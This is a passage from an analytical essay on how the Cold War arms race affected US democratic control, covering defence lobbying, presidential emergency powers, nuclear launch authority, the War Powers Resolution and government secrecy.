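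In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union probably had no more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar this caused. Kennedy still won two increases in the defence budget, which together raised it by more than 15 per cent, according to the publisher's summary of Preble (2004), *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*. That September the intelligence agencies corrected their official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. At the JFK Library panel, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Kennedy had asked McNamara why they had to buy so many. Naftali said the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme putting the country behind in four years' time.

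Political pressure shows more clearly in a memorandum that Kermit Gordon, the budget director, sent to President Johnson in December 1963 (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). Gordon attached estimates of Soviet deaths in a nuclear war. Without any Minuteman missiles, the other American forces would kill about 115 million people. With 950 Minutemen the figure rose to 158 million, and another 450 would add only 7 million. Gordon told Johnson that people increasingly recognised that further additions to the strategic forces would serve almost no useful purpose. A slower build-up, he wrote, "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public". The wording suggests that he thought it would have been unacceptable earlier, and that the size of the force had depended partly on what politicians could defend. However, some of that pressure came from voters, and a government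 that builds more missiles than necessary because voters want them is still responding to voters.

The Air Force did not get all it wanted either. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, recalled that McNamara's sharpest quarrel with the Air Force was over its much larger plans for the Minuteman missile (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that analysts underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than they had overestimated them, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since 1961.

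### Contracts and votes

Members of Congress might support military spending because the places they represent have large defence contracts. But the Pentagon might also direct contracts to places whose members already support that spending. These explanations are hard to tell apart because, under either one, the contracts and the votes for military spending would come from the same places.

In *The Reciprocal Relationship between State Defense Interest and Committee Representation in Congress* (1999), Carsey and Rundquist tested whether states with members on the defence committees later received more contract money per person, and whether states with more contract money later gained seats on those committees. They concluded that the influence ran both ways. This is much stronger evidence about who gets contracts than about the size of the defence budget, because members can compete for shares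 of a fixed sum as easily as a growing one.

Rundquist and Carsey, in *Congress and Defense Spending* (2002), also found that ten states had received 75 per cent of defence contracts and expenditures since the Second World War. Senators from the other forty may still have defence spending to protect, because the main contractor on a weapon passes much of the work to other firms. The location of its headquarters is therefore a poor guide to where the money ends up.

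In *The American Warfare State* (2014), the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe mapped the facilities of leading arms firms and followed contracts down to the subcontractors. She found defence money in every state and most congressional districts. She acknowledges that most quantitative research finds no systematic effect of local defence money on votes, but says earlier scholars counted the money without measuring how much a place depended on it. A factory with 2,000 jobs matters more in a rural county with little other industry than in Los Angeles. Taking this dependence into account, she argues that dependent districts do push their representatives towards more defence spending, whatever those representatives think about national security.

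Any local effect has to be judged against the difference between the parties. Thorpe scored each House member from 0, for always opposing defence spending, to 1, for always supporting it. Republicans averaged 0.88 and Democrats 0.41, a gap of nearly half the scale. The War Prevention Initiative summarises another study of congressional votes, which found that party and the make-up of the district mattered but local bases and arms factories did not appear to. In that study, members from districts with lower unemployment were more likely to support military spending, the opposite of what one would expect if they were mainly seeking local jobs.

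Contracts may have caused part of the party gap. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, notes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans in the 1950s, and that the reverse was true by the 1980s. Between those decades, contracts moved to the South and West, where Republicans were gaining voters. If contracts helped to change the parties' positions, a study that treats party as a separate cause will understate the influence of contracts. But in the same years Vietnam turned many Democrats against the military, and civil rights did much to move the white South to the Republicans, so the parties' positions would probably have changed to some extent without the contracts.

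The House votes Thorpe lists begin in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so they are better evidence on whether the interest in defence spending lasts beyond the threat than on how Congress behaved during the arms race. That year the House voted 244 to 188 against removing $1.2 billion of extra defence money, and 272 to 160 against taking $1.5 billion from missile defence.

Members of Congress add fairly small sums for particular programmes. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Fiscal Year 2025 Congressional Pentagon Budget Increases for the Full-Year CR* (2025) counted 463 increases to weapons and research accounts, worth nearly $15 billion, or less than 2 per cent of a defence budget of roughly $890 billion. The count leaves out spending that the Pentagon wanted to cut but did not dare to, which may be the larger part of the problem.

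### Cancelled weapons and the cuts after 1989

Presidents and Congress did cancel or cut back major weapons during the race, even though the contractors were among the biggest firms in the country. Eisenhower and Kennedy both cut back the B-70 bomber. Congress voted extra money for it, but McNamara declined to spend much of that money, and only two B-70s ever flew. In 1962 Kennedy cancelled Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers. In 1975 Congress voted to shut down Safeguard, a costly defence against missiles, within months of its entering service. In 1985 it limited the large MX missile to 50 launchers, half of what President Reagan was asking for.

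Some weapons programs survived cancellation. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but research money kept the project alive, and Reagan ordered 100 of the aircraft in 1981. The makers had lobbied hard for it, but Reagan had also just won an election on a promise to rearm, so the revival is weak evidence that contractors had overridden the voters.

The end of the arms race was the largest test of Melman's theory, which does not fit the scale of the decline that followed. By White House figures, defence spending fell from about 5.5 per cent of GDP in 1989 to 2.9 per cent in 1999. After inflation, total defence spending fell by about 30 per cent and weapons purchases by more than half. The number of people on active duty fell from 2.1 million to 1.4 million. The defence industry lost more than a million jobs, and several of its best-known firms merged or sold their arms businesses.

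Congress resisted some of the cuts to weapons programmes after the Cold War. Thorpe writes that it failed to end a single weapons production line after the Soviet collapse, although officials had testified that many were no longer necessary. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary from 1989 to 1993, tried repeatedly to cancel the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, but Congress kept paying for it. When President George H. W. Bush tried to stop the Seawolf submarine programme after the first boat, Congress restored money for a second, partly to keep a shipyard open. Local interests were strong enough to save the shipyard for a few years, but the navy got only three of the 29 submarines it had planned.

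Military bases had been even harder to close, and for about a decade before 1988 the Pentagon closed no major ones. Congress then let an independent commission choose which bases to close, and limited itself to accepting or rejecting the whole list. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases. Members plainly knew that local interests were distorting their decisions, and they used ordinary legislation to get around the problem.

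US military spending did not return to its level before the Cold War. At its lowest, in the late 1990s, it still took a larger share of the economy than in 1940, when Germany was overrunning Europe and the US Army was smaller than its rivals'. Contractors were only one cause of this apparent ratchet. The country had also taken on alliances in Europe and Asia that most of its leaders wanted to keep.

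### Ordinary lobbying with unusual secrets

Most lobbying for weapons during the Cold War was ordinary interest-group politics. Farmers defend their subsidies in much the same way, because each farmer gains a lot and each taxpayer loses little. The lobbying led to waste and to weapons the country could have done without, but Congress could still reject weapons programmes and often did. Voters could also remove the party in power, as they narrowly did in 1960 when they elected John F. Kennedy, who had attacked the Republicans' defence policy.

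The arms lobby's claims are harder for outsiders to check than those of other lobbies. Anyone can look up the price of wheat, but in 1960 only a few officials could estimate the number of Soviet missiles, and some of them worked for a military service that wanted the money. Voters chose between Kennedy and Richard Nixon with a badly false picture of the military balance, which the executive branch corrected only after the election. This was a real loss of democratic control, though it lasted about four years and did not stop anyone from speaking, voting or standing for office.

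## Emergency powers and the presidency

Several hundred people have to agree before a legislature can act, so it works slowly and in public. Members who fear a sudden attack have good reason to let the president act before they do. After an ordinary war, they can take the power back when peace comes. An arms race has no such moment, and a member who proposes ending the emergency can seem to be denying the danger. Meanwhile, officials come to rely on the emergency powers for everyday work.

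In the United States, Congress itself gave presidents most of their emergency powers. After a three-year study, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) blamed "Congressional mandate, not Executive usurpation". Congress often wrote emergency laws in haste and without an end date, so later presidents could use them in ways nobody had foreseen. An 1861 law let the cavalry buy fodder while Congress was out of session. Presidents used it to pay for marines in Lebanon in 1958 and for troops in Southeast Asia.

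### Truman's emergency of 1950

On 16 December 1950, as Chinese armies drove American and allied troops out of North Korea, Truman proclaimed a national emergency. He warned of "world conquest by communist imperialism" and called on farmers, workers and businessmen to make sacrifices. He named no statute and claimed no specific power in the proclamation. Officials described it as mainly a rallying cry, according to The Charlotte News (1950).

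The proclamation also activated powers that some laws gave the president only in a war or a declared emergency. The New York Times' *President Proclaims a National Emergency* (1950) described most of these powers as nominal, though one let the government take back many airfields and factories built during the Second World War. The Defense Production Act had already given Truman the most important powers for mobilisation.

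Truman's emergency outlasted the fighting in Korea because no law set an end date and no president chose to end it. In 1968 President Johnson relied on it to limit American companies' investments abroad. He wanted to protect the dollar, which had little to do with the communist conquest Truman had warned of.

The war in Vietnam and the invasion of Cambodia led senators to re-examine what presidents could do alone. In 1971 Charles Mathias, a Republican, proposed a study of ending Truman's national emergency, then the only one known to be in force. A special committee led by Mathias and Frank Church, a Democrat, began work in January 1973 and soon found three more. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the bank failures of 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared the other two over a postal strike in 1970 and foreign trade in 1971.

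Nobody had an up-to-date list of the powers that these emergencies activated. The committee's staff searched computer tapes of federal law for words such as "invasion" and "national defense". They picked out 470 statutes from several thousand results. These allowed a president to seize property, take control of transport and communications, and restrict travel. He could declare any part of the country a military zone and have people jailed for disobeying his orders there. If he found that the nation was threatened with attack, he could stop publishing his regulations.

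Presidents used only some of the 470 statutes available to them. The military-zone law dated from 1942, when the government used it to punish Japanese Americans who defied orders removing them from their homes. No Cold War president used it that way. The arms race was also only part of the reason the statutes were available. Any declared emergency could activate many of them, so Roosevelt's emergency declaration during the bank failures would have kept much of this power available even if Truman had never issued his proclamation.

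### From four emergencies to about fifty

The House voted 388 to 5 for a reform bill in September 1975, and a year later President Ford signed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976). The act repealed the military-zone law and, after a two-year delay, ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies. Congress took back a large body of emergency power while the arms race continued, which is evidence against the fourth link in the chain, the claim that the losses outlast the threat.

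For new emergencies, the act requires a president to publish the declaration, name the laws he intends to use, and renew the emergency every year or let it lapse. Congress is supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months. At first it could end one by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both houses and does not go to the president. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overrule the executive with votes that bypass the president, so Congress switched to a joint resolution, which a president can veto. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house. In 2019, Donald Trump used his veto to keep his emergency at the Mexican border in force after both houses voted to end it.

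The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 2026. At least 47 were still in force in June 2026, and the status of several others is unclear. According to the list, Congress has ended only one, the Covid-19 emergency, in 2023. President Trump declared another emergency in August 2026 to protect the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

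The rise from four emergencies to about fifty is less serious than it looks, because most of the current ones impose economic sanctions on particular foreign governments or groups, and each activates only the laws that the president names. Little of the increase dates from the arms race with the Soviet Union. Presidents made 12 of the 91 declarations before the Soviet Union dissolved, and only one of those, which Jimmy Carter used to freeze Iranian government property, is clearly still in force.

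Export controls are more closely connected to the arms race. Congress had passed laws to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc, but it let the law in force expire several times from 1983 onwards. Each time, the president declared an emergency to keep the rules in place. After the law expired in 2001, the rules depended on an emergency declaration for 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent replacement. President Trump was still renewing that emergency in 2025. An expiry date is a weak check if the president can use another statute to continue the same policy.

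Yearly renewal has become a formality too. The emergency that George W. Bush declared after the September 2001 attacks has now been renewed for the 25th time, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, said nobody had decided that a companion order should be permanent, but "it became permanent anyway".

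### The steel seizure

In the spring of 1952 the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on wages, and the union called a strike for 9 April. The United States was fighting in Korea and rearming its European allies. Hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The managers and workers stayed at their jobs. Truman told Congress about the seizure and invited it to legislate, but it took no action.

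Truman had other options. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days. He disliked that law, which Congress had passed over his veto. The union had also already put off its strike for more than 80 days at his request. The Defense Production Act let him requisition property, but only through a slow procedure. His lawyers relied instead on powers they said the constitution gave him as chief executive and commander-in-chief.

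The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that any presidential power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued for the dissenters that Truman had acted to protect defence programmes that Congress had approved, and only until Congress could decide what to do.

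Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority, but his separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. He has his own powers and all that Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he has to rely on his own powers alone.
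3. If the act goes against the will of Congress, his power is at its lowest. He has only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the same subject.

Jackson put the seizure in the third category. Congress had provided other ways of handling such disputes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during strikes. He also doubted that a president needed emergency powers of his own, because Congress could grant them quickly and had often done so. He noted that the attorney general had counted 99 such laws in 1939. He suspected the constitution's framers had feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". He contrasted Germany, whose pre-Nazi constitution let the president suspend individual rights, with Britain, where parliament kept control of emergency powers throughout the war.

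The steel seizure case was easier to decide against a president than most wartime cases. The seizure took place at home, it affected rich companies with good lawyers, and the judges needed no secret information to understand it. A court asked to stop a bombing raid would have had much less information. Congress had never declared war on North Korea, and by then both the war and Truman were unpopular. William Rehnquist, a law clerk at the Court that year and later chief justice, thought public opinion had influenced the result.

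Even so, the ruling is strong evidence against the third link, the claim that mobilisation weakens checks and rights. Truman disagreed with the ruling but returned the mills at once. The workers then struck for 53 days. Arms production suffered, but the army in Korea kept fighting.

*Youngstown* does little to limit the powers that Congress chooses to give away, because a president who uses them falls into Jackson's first category. In 1956, in peacetime, Congress replaced an older law on seizing arms factories with a shorter one that dropped most of its limits. According to the Senate Special Committee, a president who judged war to be imminent could now take over any plant that refused a weapons order. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court went further and allowed the president to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, although no statute directly authorised this. It did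 so partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

### The power to launch nuclear weapons

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express authority. In 1948 a National Security Council paper confirmed that the decision to use atomic weapons belonged to the president. No statute directly assigns this decision to the president, and the authority rests on executive policy and his position as commander-in-chief.

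Missiles then made the decision much more urgent. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, or less if a submarine fired it from close by. Detecting the attack and sending out orders would take up part of that time, so a president who wanted to launch American missiles before they were hit might have ten minutes or less to decide. He could consult advisers but did not have to. Once he had identified himself with a code, officers would pass his order to the crews. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but neither Congress nor the secretary of defence can veto a launch.

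The president was not always the only person who could order a nuclear launch. Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him, and his successors kept versions of this arrangement. Because they feared a surprise attack, presidents had allowed unelected officers to make the decision in some circumstances.

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons changed the whole presidency. In his view, a president who could start a nuclear war alone seemed entitled to lesser powers, such as starting smaller wars without Congress. Wills also traced the secrecy of the later national security state to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with money that few members of Congress knew about.

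Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, made a more strictly constitutional case in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). Congress has the constitutional power to declare war but has not formally declared one since the Second World War. Scarry also reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading military power across the population. Earlier wars needed the cooperation of many soldiers, who could refuse to fight. Because a nuclear war needs only a few, citizens also lose this power to block a war. She concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic government.

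One reply is that the constitution never required Congress to vote before a president retaliated. In 1787 its drafters changed Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" it, so that a president could repel sudden attacks. This is a good defence of retaliating without a vote, but a poor one of using nuclear weapons first, when there may be days or weeks to consult Congress. American plans for defending Western Europe relied heavily on the threat of first use.

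Others point out that Congress has paid for these weapons every year and could pass a law restricting their use. It has considered bills to forbid first use without a declaration of war, but has passed none. Congress may agree with the policy. That would make the arrangement more legitimate, but Congress would still have no say in the most important decision, which is whether to use the weapons.

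Wills's broader claim is harder to establish. Truman could send troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress because he had a standing army with divisions already in Japan, and he would have had them without the bomb. Control of the bomb also didn't protect presidents from the courts or Congress. Truman lost in *Youngstown*, and Nixon had full authority over nuclear weapons when Congress forced him from office in 1974. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said that during Nixon's last days he had told commanders to check any unusual order with him, a safeguard that had no basis in law.

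The narrower claim is sound. In Lasswell's terms, Congress keeps its authority to declare war but would have no control over the start of a nuclear war. The arms race caused this loss of control more directly than it caused any other loss in the American record, and the loss has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years. It is less clear how much of this loss the race required. Missile submarines could survive a first strike, so a president did not have to answer an attack within minutes. The very short decision time came partly from a choice to keep land-based missiles ready for immediate launch.

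### The War Powers Resolution

Congress tried to recover some control over conventional wars in November 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal needs the extra time, unless Congress authorises the operation. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution.

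Presidents weakened the War Powers Resolution by disputing when it applied. Its 60-day limit runs from a report that forces have entered hostilities, so most presidents have sent reports that avoid saying so. In 1983 Congress authorised Ronald Reagan to keep marines in Lebanon for 18 months, though he withdrew them long before then. In 1987 he sent the navy to escort tankers in the Persian Gulf, where it fought Iranian forces without a vote of approval from Congress. George H. W. Bush asked Congress for its support before attacking Iraq in January 1991, but said he did not need its approval.

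The law had its hardest test in 2026, during an American war with Iran. In June both houses passed a concurrent resolution directing President Trump to withdraw. CBS News reports in *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) that it was the first such measure to pass both houses. Trump had vetoed two earlier joint resolutions to end hostilities, over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that he ignored the June vote. Administrations of both parties have held that a concurrent resolution cannot bind a president, and *Chadha* gives them a strong argument.

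Republicans lost heavily in that November's congressional elections, and CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that the war was among voters' main concerns. Sixteen days after the elections, the Senate rejected another resolution by 48 votes to 51. Some opponents of the war now hope to cut off its funding instead, but Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) reports one senator's warning that a president can move funds within the Pentagon. Because this is a shooting war, it is weak evidence about arms races themselves, but it does show that voters can still punish a president's party for a war that Congress has failed to stop.

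### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the ratchet its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argues that government shrinks from its peak after a crisis but remains larger than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. He compares it with the trend because government was already growing before each crisis, so growth alone doesn't show that the crisis had a lasting effect. Higgs cares more about the scope of government's powers than about its spending. He explains the ratchet partly by changes in belief, since people who have lived with a new power come to fear it less.

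The table below applies this to the main emergency and war powers that American presidents held or gained during the Cold War.

| Power | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control wages, prices and credit | Lapsed | Expired in 1953 |
| Detain suspected spies and saboteurs without trial in an emergency | Lapsed | Granted in 1950, never used, repealed in 1971 |
| Draft men into the forces | Lapsed | Ended in 1973, though registration returned in 1980 |
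| Use statutes activated by Truman's emergency | Lapsed | Ended in 1978 |
| Send forces into combat without a vote | Cut back | War Powers Resolution, 1973, weakly enforced |
| Declare open-ended emergencies | Cut back | Yearly renewal since the 1976 act |
| Control foreign payments and trade in peacetime | Cut back | Congress passed a narrower law in 1977, which presidents have used heavily |
| Give defence orders priority over civilian ones | Stayed | Congress keeps renewing it |
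| Control exports of sensitive technology | Stayed | Now has a permanent law |
| Order the use of nuclear weapons | Stayed | No legal limit on first use |

The powers that lapsed, including those that most burdened ordinary people, count against Higgs, because he predicts that some part of such powers will survive. The powers that Congress limited fit his pattern fairly well, especially since presidents and the courts later weakened those limits. The surviving powers fit the broader fear that arms races leave permanent powers, but some of them barely shrank, so "ratchet" does not quite describe them.

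The evidence supports Higgs's explanation less well than the pattern he describes. Americans had lived under Truman's emergency for more than twenty years when Congress turned against it, so familiarity had not protected the power from challenge. But Congress acted after Vietnam and Watergate, during a thaw with Moscow, and might not have acted without those scandals.

T is also a guess. Presidents had been gaining power since at least 1933, and some of the surviving powers might have appeared without a Soviet rival. The power to impose economic sanctions is a good example, because presidents have used it most since the Cold War ended. It is much harder to imagine that, without an arms race, a president would have only ten minutes to decide whether to fight a nuclear war.

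## Secrecy and public control

Much of a country's lead in a technology race is knowledge, which is harder for a rival to gauge than soldiers and ships, but far easier to copy than to discover. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed to Moscow. To keep such a lead, a government has to control what scientists publish and vet the people it trusts with secrets.

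Secrecy weakens democratic control in two ways. Voters and most legislators cannot judge a policy without seeing the facts behind it, as in the missile gap election of 1960. The officials who decide what is secret may also be the ones whom disclosure would embarrass, so they can use secrecy to hide their mistakes as well as weapons. In 1997 a commission on government secrecy, which Congress had set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, called secrecy a form of regulation. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* adds that the public cannot know the extent or content of this regulation, as it can with other kinds.

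### Secret from birth

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission but kept much of the army's wartime secrecy. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate power. Anyone who gave such data to a foreign country in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

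Ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but information that fits the definition of restricted data is secret without any such decision. It is "born classified", as the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* explains, and stays secret until the government releases it. On the usual reading, this rule covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out from library books. Congress replaced the 1946 act in 1954 but kept this rule, which is still in force.

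Secrecy covered the number of American atomic bombs as well as technical data, such as how to build a warhead, most of which is of little use to voters. In early 1949 Senator Brien McMahon complained in a speech that only a few officials knew whether the country had five atomic bombs or five hundred. McMahon chaired the joint committee of Congress that oversaw the atomic programme, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep that committee fully informed. The other members of Congress voted on the defence budget without knowing how many bombs the country had, though the bomb was its most important weapon.

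### Secret inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep private inventors' work secret through the patent system. If the head of a government agency with an interest in the matter thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor can claim compensation, but can go to prison for revealing the invention while the order is in effect.

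The government cancelled 6,575 secrecy orders on inventions after the Second World War, according to the reference article *Invention Secrecy Act*. By 1951 nearly 2,400 were in force. Under the 1951 act, officials must renew an order each year to keep it in force, except during a war or national emergency. Because of the emergency Truman declared, they did not have to renew orders until 1978. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017. *Your patent sucks*, a video programme about patents, gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. If that is right, the total has nearly tripled since 1951, although the Soviet Union, the rival that prompted the law, no longer exists.

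These orders affect few people. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 new orders a year out of 600,000 applications. The official figure for 2017 was higher, at 132, but only 39 of those orders applied to private inventors whose work the government had no stake in. Publicity has sometimes been enough to reverse an order. In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a device for encrypting messages, and withdrew it within weeks after his university protested.

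### The Reynolds case

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed the executive to keep secrets from judges. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

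Fisher (2007), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, points out that the government first relied on hearsay rules and an old law about keeping official files to withhold the report, without claiming that it contained military secrets. The Air Force secretary raised the secret mission only after Judge William Kirkpatrick ruled for the widows. Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to let him read the report and decide for himself. When it refused, he treated the negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000.

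The Supreme Court overturned this by six votes to three. The opinion by Vinson (1953), in *U.S. v. Reynolds*, lays down a procedure for such claims:

1. The head of the department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim of privilege.
2. The judge decides whether the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret.
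3. If they do, the judge should not insist on examining the evidence, even alone in chambers.

The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim of secrecy. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds however great the need. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who nine months earlier had voted to let Truman keep the steel mills, referred openly to the arms race, writing that the country was in "a time of vigorous preparation for national defense" and that new electronic devices had to stay secret. He also thought the widows should have accepted an offer to question the three surviving crew members. The widows later settled for $170,000.

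The Air Force declassified the report in 1996, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described the negligence and mentioned the secret equipment without giving details about it. The families blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Fisher adds that when the widows' lawyers asked whether the Air Force had ordered changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating and fires, the government answered no. The report showed that this was false.

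The families went back to court, alleging fraud, and lost. The Justice Department's *Herring v. United States* argues that the secretary's claim could honestly have referred to the bomber's workings as well as the equipment on board. The courts accepted that in 1950 an enemy might have learned something from the B-29's faults. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of fraud, but it does not justify the rule, because Kirkpatrick could have read the report in private, held back any sensitive lines and given the widows the rest.

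*Reynolds* is evidence for the third link because it weakened a check that lower courts had been applying. In several cases during the 1940s, judges had demanded to see disputed documents themselves. The privilege remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2006 a federal court relied on it to dismiss a suit by Khaled El-Masri, who alleged that he had been illegally detained and tortured in a CIA programme.

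### The radiation experiments

Officials also used secrecy to hide things they had done on purpose. President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, appointed in 1994, reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to harm anyone. But between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, to help set safety limits for people who worked with it. There is little evidence that they told the patients what it was. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding country to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants.

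The committee concluded that officials had kept information about human experiments secret for fear of embarrassment, lawsuits and public misunderstanding. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify any document on such experiments that might turn public opinion against the government or lead to a lawsuit.

The arms race did not cause all of this. The plutonium injections began during the Second World War, and doctors of that period often experimented on patients without proper consent in research unrelated to weapons. But secrecy kept people from learning what had happened to them, so they could not complain, sue or ask their representatives to investigate. The committee eventually assembled more than 1.6 million pages of records. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, this disclosure and the other large ones of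 the time all followed pressure from the public, journalists or Congress.

### How much was secret

The Moynihan Commission produced the best numbers on the whole classification system, although it called some of them extremely rough. In 1995, government employees made about 3.6 million decisions to classify information, nearly 400,000 of them at the top secret level. More than 1.5 billion pages of records over 25 years old were still classified. Two million officials and soldiers and another million people in industry could mark information as classified. Fewer than 5,400 of them had the authority to classify information for the first time, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. The rest did 94 per cent of the classifying by applying earlier decisions to new documents.

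Nobody knows how much of this secrecy was unnecessary. The office that oversaw classification estimated that 1 to 10 per cent of classified documents should not have been secret. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees proposed rules that would have made roughly nine-tenths of them ineligible for classification. The commission found that one agency had classified an invitation to its "family day" because the person who signed it was under cover.

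Since 1951, presidents have set the rules on classification by executive order, except for nuclear information. The commission called congressional oversight of how agencies carried out these rules "virtually nonexistent". Officials briefed only a few members of Congress on the most sensitive military and intelligence programmes, and only orally. The B-2 bomber was less secret, but Congress paid for it for years before most members could see what it would cost. The Air Force planned to buy 132. After the aircraft and its price became public in 1988 and 1989, opposition grew, and the government ended up with 21. The collapse of the Soviet Union had much to do with that reduction, so the case is only weak evidence that secrecy had protected the programme from opposition.

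The system shrank somewhat after the Cold War. The number of special intelligence compartments fell from an estimated 800 in the late 1980s to about 300. In 1995 President Clinton ordered that most records become public after 25 years unless an agency could justify an exemption. The commission's main proposal was a law to govern classification. Its congressional members introduced a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress did not pass it. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out.

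### Consent after the fact

Some of this secrecy served the public. The Moynihan Commission's *Overview* argues that governments need secrecy to achieve surprise, protect informants and let officials consider unpopular options. It cites the talks that preceded President Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and the U-2, the spy aircraft that Lockheed developed in the 1950s to watch the Soviet Union. The U-2 made the flights that Eisenhower could not mention during the missile gap controversy.

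In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi tries to reconcile secrecy with public consent. A democracy needs to hide some things from its enemies, but it also needs public support, and citizens have good reason to distrust leaders they cannot check. Colaresi's solution is retrospective oversight, in which the government keeps its secrets for a time and they are later brought out through legislators with investigative powers, a free press and freedom of information laws. The expectation of later disclosure gives leaders a reason to behave well now and citizens a reason to support policies they can't yet see. Colaresi argues that such oversight makes democracies stronger abroad, and he reports that democracies with more of it have done better in international disputes.

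His argument shows that secrecy and consent are compatible in principle. It depends on disclosure coming soon enough to hold someone accountable, and on a later government being able to correct the secret decision. After a nuclear war, for example, voters could not review the decision or have it corrected. In the American case, the argument also depends on whether the press and the information laws actually worked, because Congress did little to oversee classification.

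### The press and the Freedom of Information Act

The press won a major case against the government in 1971. The New York Times had begun to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence official, had copied. The Nixon administration obtained court orders that halted publication for about two weeks. The Supreme Court then ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a restraint, and publication resumed.

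The ruling made it very hard for a president to stop a newspaper from printing a secret it already has, but it gave nobody a right to obtain secrets and did not protect leakers. Ellsberg went on trial and might have gone to prison for decades if the judge had not dismissed the case in 1973 over government misconduct.

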